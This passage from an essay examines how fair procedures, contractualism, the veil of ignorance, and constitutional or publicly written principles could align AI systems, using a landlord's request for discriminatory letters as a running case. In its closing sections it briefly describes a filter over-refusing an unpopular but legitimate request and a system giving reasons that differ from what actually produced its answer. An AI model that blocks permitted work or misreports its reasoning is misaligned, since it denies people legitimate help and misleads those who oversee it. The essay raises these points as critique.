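The third is to combine people's views, either by continually collecting and adding up their ethical preferences or by letting them deliberate and vote on general rules. Gabriel thought the first method would bring back the faults of preferences and run into the impossibility theorems of social choice. Voting on general rules avoids some of these problems, because a population could settle a system's "constitution" and leave the details to lower-level rules.

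These procedures can lead to different results for the landlord. If 80 of his town's 100 residents would let him choose tenants by religion, a vote would allow the letters, while a human rights standard or the veil of ignorance would rule them out. A procedure can give everyone an equal say and still produce a rule that treats some people unfairly, so one has to know which sense of "fair" is meant before trusting the result.

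### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that AI systems should be aligned with whatever principles emerge from fair processes. Developers often say instead that a system should follow its user's intentions, or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling think these aims are incomplete, because they give too little guidance to systems that work in many settings and affect many parties. They also think the usual justification for the aims is of the wrong kind, because it ignores the need to justify a system's actions to the people affected. They argue that principles reached through fair processes would be fuller and more sensitive to context, and would reveal neglected ways in which systems can go wrong.

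*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) had already considered settling conflicts between a system's users and the wider society by rules that set the scope of each party's claims. It argued that these rules should be chosen through fair social deliberation and have people's active support.

This is close to what Rawls said in 1958, when he also asked whether people could justify their claims to one another. On a simple count of harms, the landlord's request might pass, because he would otherwise lose several good tenants, while each applicant can probably find another flat. On Rawls's test, the landlord's convenience doesn't count, because he is claiming a power to exclude people by religion that he would not acknowledge if another landlord used it against him.

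Rawls limited his argument to practices, and a widely used assistant is arguably part of one. It creates positions, such as those of the user who makes a request and the stranger whom the answer affects. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argued that egalitarian principles of justice apply to AI where it helps shape a society's basic institutions. Such systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off.

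But Rawls proposed two definite principles and used them to exclude unjust claims. For Gabriel and Keeling, the principles come from the process, so one can't know whether the landlord's claim is excluded until the process has produced them. Rawls's participants also justified their claims to each other, whereas here a company has to justify a machine's behaviour to people who may never have used it.

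Their account also avoids a weakness of the 1958 argument, because deciding how an assistant should behave requires only Rawls's more secure conclusion, that the landlord's gain is no reason to have a rule under which machines write such letters.

*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on randomness in automated decisions, uses the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have claims of strength 3 and 1 to a single hospital bed, a weighted lottery could give the first a 75 per cent chance and the second 25 per cent. This seems fair when both claims are legitimate. But if a rental applicant's claim to equal treatment has strength 10 and the landlord's wish to refuse him has strength 1, a lottery would let the landlord discriminate in about one of every eleven cases. Unjust claims must therefore be excluded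 before the rest are treated in proportion.

### Standards for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that adding up people's stated preferences often measures the wrong thing. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a system that reproduces copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The total may be a good estimate of their enjoyment, but it doesn't show that copying the stories is acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the developer might give copyright holders a veto. They rely on Scanlon's later view that people owe it to one another to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

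For judgments about harm, they suggest choosing the raters whom the harm would affect most directly, or giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Those most affected may deserve priority, or they may simply know more about the harm. Deferring to the strongest objection is risky because it may come from a tenant who hates seeing his new neighbours treated decently.

They also distinguish a method of combining judgments from a standard of what is right. A developer may give members of a minority five times the usual weight only because she has found that this produces fewer unfair answers, without thinking that their interests matter five times as much.

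Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI system to follow standards suited to its role instead of satisfying humanity's total preferences. They think everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. A good general assistant would admit that it is unsure what a user wants and leave hard choices to him. It would respect other people's values as well as the user's considered values, which may take priority over his immediate requests. It might try to dissuade an angry user from hurting someone, and refuse if he asked it to do the harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do some of this when they ask raters whether an answer is harmless.

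Whether a request for a cruel letter expresses an unjust preference depends on what the letter would impose on someone, and the AI's role helps to show this. An assistant for novelists might reasonably write such a letter from a bigoted landlord to a fictional family, but in a letting agent's system the same words would turn away a real one.

But a role can itself be unjust, like that of a plantation overseer, whose duties every slaveholder understood. The proposal deals with this by requiring everyone with a relevant stake to agree, which would include the slaves. The way they reach agreement then matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend bargaining and social-contract approaches as more politically practical than adding up preferences. In the earlier society of 90 slaveholders and 10 slaves, the slaves couldn't buy their freedom once their losses fell to 15 each, so a negotiation that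 began from their actual positions would have left them enslaved.

### Shortcuts to an agreement

A related proposal, resource-rational contractualism, began as a theory of how people make moral judgments. On this theory, the ideal moral judgment is the one that rational people would agree on if they bargained. Nobody has time to work that out for every decision, so people rely on shortcuts, such as familiar rules and rough estimates of who gains and loses. For example, customers in a café queue normally follow the rule that everybody waits, but they will let someone go to the front to ask for a spoon because they can see that they would all agree to this if they discussed it.

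An AI system could likewise follow a rule in ordinary cases and reason more carefully about unusual ones. This resembles Hare's two levels of moral thinking, except that the simple rules stand in for an agreement among people rather than a sum of their satisfactions.

Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence*, examine how much of philosophical contractualism this theory captures. They suggest that a modified version, centred on impartial deliberation, could help to identify principles for AI and let systems reason about morality efficiently. The modification matters for unjust preferences. Braithwaite's method for Matthew and Luke also predicted what bargainers might agree on, and it rewarded Matthew for being able to threaten more noise. A machine that imitated such bargains would reproduce their unfairness. Matthew would gain nothing from his threat if the machine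 instead approximated what people would accept when deliberating impartially.

### Harvesting trees behind a veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested which principle people choose for an AI assistant when they don't know their own position. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from separate fields, some dense and some sparse. Participants chose whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, by working in the dense fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some chose before learning which field was theirs, and others chose after.

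In the basic version, participants believed that the others were people and that a larger harvest would earn them a larger bonus. The others were actually computer programs, and the researchers paid everyone the full harvesting bonus. They recruited 2,508 participants for five studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst off |
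| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Live computer game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Only the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

An odds ratio above 1 means the veil made people more likely to help the worst off. If 40 per cent would do so when they knew their positions, a ratio of 2.6 means about 63 per cent would do so behind the veil. The two large studies are the best guide because the estimates from the small ones are very imprecise. In the first study, the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6.

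The researchers then assigned participants to new fields, which gave some a selfish reason to change their minds, and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off repeated that choice even though the other principle would now benefit them, compared with 30 per cent of those who had made it knowing their positions. The veil had no such effect on participants who had first chosen the largest harvest, about 30 per cent of whom repeated their choice with or without it.

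Most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst off, as Rawls would have expected, but caution doesn't seem to have been the main reason. In the first study, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. Participants gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been describing the choice rather than their reasons for it.

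If the finding is right, it supports using the veil as a practical tool but not as a proof. Rawls meant his argument to work even for self-interested people, but these participants seem to have chosen fairly because the veil made them think about fairness. Someone who doubts that fairness should matter would learn little from the result.

The experiment also involves no unjust preference. Participants who chose the largest harvest wanted help for the dense fields, and nobody had to work for anyone else. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that future experiments offer more principles, such as a guaranteed minimum combined with the largest harvest above it. To test Rawls's argument more directly, they could let the assistant take trees from players in the sparse fields and give them to players in the dense ones, and see whether participants still refuse as the gains grow.

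### A chooser with no place in society

People in veil-of-ignorance experiments have still spent their lives rich or poor, whereas a language model has no class, childhood or family. In the draft *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) asks whether such models might come closer to Rawls's imagined chooser. They have learned from the writings of many kinds of people without being any of them, which Neuman calls a "view from everywhere". Neuman proposes comparing the judgments of people, of base models trained mainly on text, and of models that developers have trained further. The study would vary the identities in classic moral dilemmas and what the chooser knows about them.

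Neuman presents this as a research programme, and the view from everywhere is still a hypothesis. A model that favours the worst off might be reasoning impartially, or it might be averaging the opinions in its training data, repeating the views of the educated English-speaking institutions that produced much of the text, or using language that developers rewarded. Comparing a base model with its later versions could show when the tendency appeared.

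To separate these explanations, Neuman recommends giving a model no identity, then a particular one, and then telling it that it doesn't know who it will be. Researchers should also test it with invented groups called Orins, Belans and Taves, since familiar names may prompt stock political answers. The case of the 90 slaveholders and 10 slaves would be a useful test. Researchers could call the slaveholders Orins and the slaves Belans, set each Belan's loss at 15, and raise each Orin's gain from 2 to 20 and then to 200. If the model starts to approve of slavery as the Orins' gains grow, it isn't excluding those gains.

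Even a consistent model would have no authority to settle the matter. Neuman points out that a government can't consult a community by asking a model what that community would say. Developers can add neglected views to the training data, but they must then decide how much weight each deserves, and whether hateful views deserve any, which requires the account of justice that the model was supposed to provide.

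### Who writes the rules

Developers already give AI systems written principles. In constitutional AI, a method researchers at Anthropic described in 2022, a system criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles. Later it compares pairs of answers by the same list and learns from those comparisons, taking over work that human raters would otherwise do. The principles can be as simple as "don't be racist" or "respect privacy". Such a principle has no exception for users who want something very badly, so as written it excludes their preference rather than outweighing it.

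One objection is that the company chooses the list. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, quote Anthropic's 2023 admission that "we wrote the constitution ourselves." Anthropic responded to this objection by asking about 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the adult population, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Participants largely agreed on most statements, but they fell into two groups that disagreed about some important ones, such as whether an AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first.

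The exercise showed that ordinary people can help to write principles, though a sample of Americans doesn't represent users elsewhere. It also showed that consulting the public may not protect against unjust preferences. Another disputed statement would have put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights. If it had been adopted, the public would have chosen a rule much like the one Rawls attacked.

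Schuster and Kilov argue that no current training method gives people who reasonably disagree with a system's decisions good reason to accept them. One possible reason is that the system is likely to be morally right, as a surgeon is likely to be medically right, but nobody has an independent way to check controversial moral judgments. The other is that the decisions came from a democratic process, as an election result does. Schuster and Kilov deny that writing the principles democratically is enough, because the system still has to learn how to apply them. If the public chose the principles for a system that advises judges on sentencing, the system could still recommend long prison terms for minor drug offences, a result that nobody voted for or foresaw.

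The same is partly true of laws, which courts sometimes apply in ways voters didn't expect. But judges give reasons and people can appeal. Schuster and Kilov want something similar for AI.

They define "reasonable" disagreement as disagreement between views that are coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, including respect for individual rights. This rules out a slaveholder's objection to equal liberty but includes disagreement over whether driverless cars should favour the young over the old, even though people who didn't know their own age might agree to favour the young. Such disagreement is a good reason for caution about contested principles, but it doesn't weaken the case for excluding the plainest injustices.

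### What the rules leave to judgment

Principles have to be interpreted in each case. Suppose the landlord tries again and asks for a letter to applicants who "wouldn't fit in". The assistant must decide whether the landlord means noise and pets or religion. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that following principles always requires such judgment. Razeghi cites recent findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the comparisons used for training.

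Raters still have to choose in those cases, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this freedom "alignment discretion." It compares raters to judges, but finds that they have too much discretion and too little scrutiny. It shows that raters in two public datasets gave some principles priority over others without saying so. A company may therefore publish fair principles and still train a system on its raters' prejudices.

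Razeghi points out that auditors who check a finished system by examining a fixed collection of answers may miss failures that appear only in the answers it gives to its own users. A system can also learn a principle without learning that nothing overrides it. Schuster and Kilov mention Delphi, a research system trained on crowdsourced moral judgments, which called genocide wrong but called it "okay" if it created jobs. Delphi may only have been reacting to a pleasant phrase, but a system that counts every benefit would be expected to make the same mistake.

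A filter may also silence people who are merely unpopular. Suppose a member of a small sect wants help with a leaflet that condemns the town's favourite festival. Many residents would find it offensive, and a rater could easily mark it as harmful. Rawls's test gives no reason to exclude his wish, because he is asking only for the freedom to argue, which he can grant to everyone else. The test does exclude the residents' wish to stop him if their only objection is disgust. It doesn't exclude the landlord himself, who can still ask the assistant what the law requires of him, or for help in arguing that the law should change.

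The test therefore protects unpopular people if those who apply it can tell an unjust demand from an unwelcome opinion, and they will sometimes fail to. Schuster and Kilov propose indirect democratic oversight, similar to how legislatures supervise officials and regulators. They also propose that AI systems give reasonable justifications for their decisions, so that people can challenge those decisions. They are encouraged by work on "deliberative alignment", which trains systems to reason better about hard questions, but warn that the reasons a system gives must be the ones that actually produced its answer.

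The sect member would at least know that the assistant had refused him, and could ask why. The applicants who received the landlord's polite letters would have a stronger complaint, but they may never learn that a machine wrote the letters or that religion was a factor.
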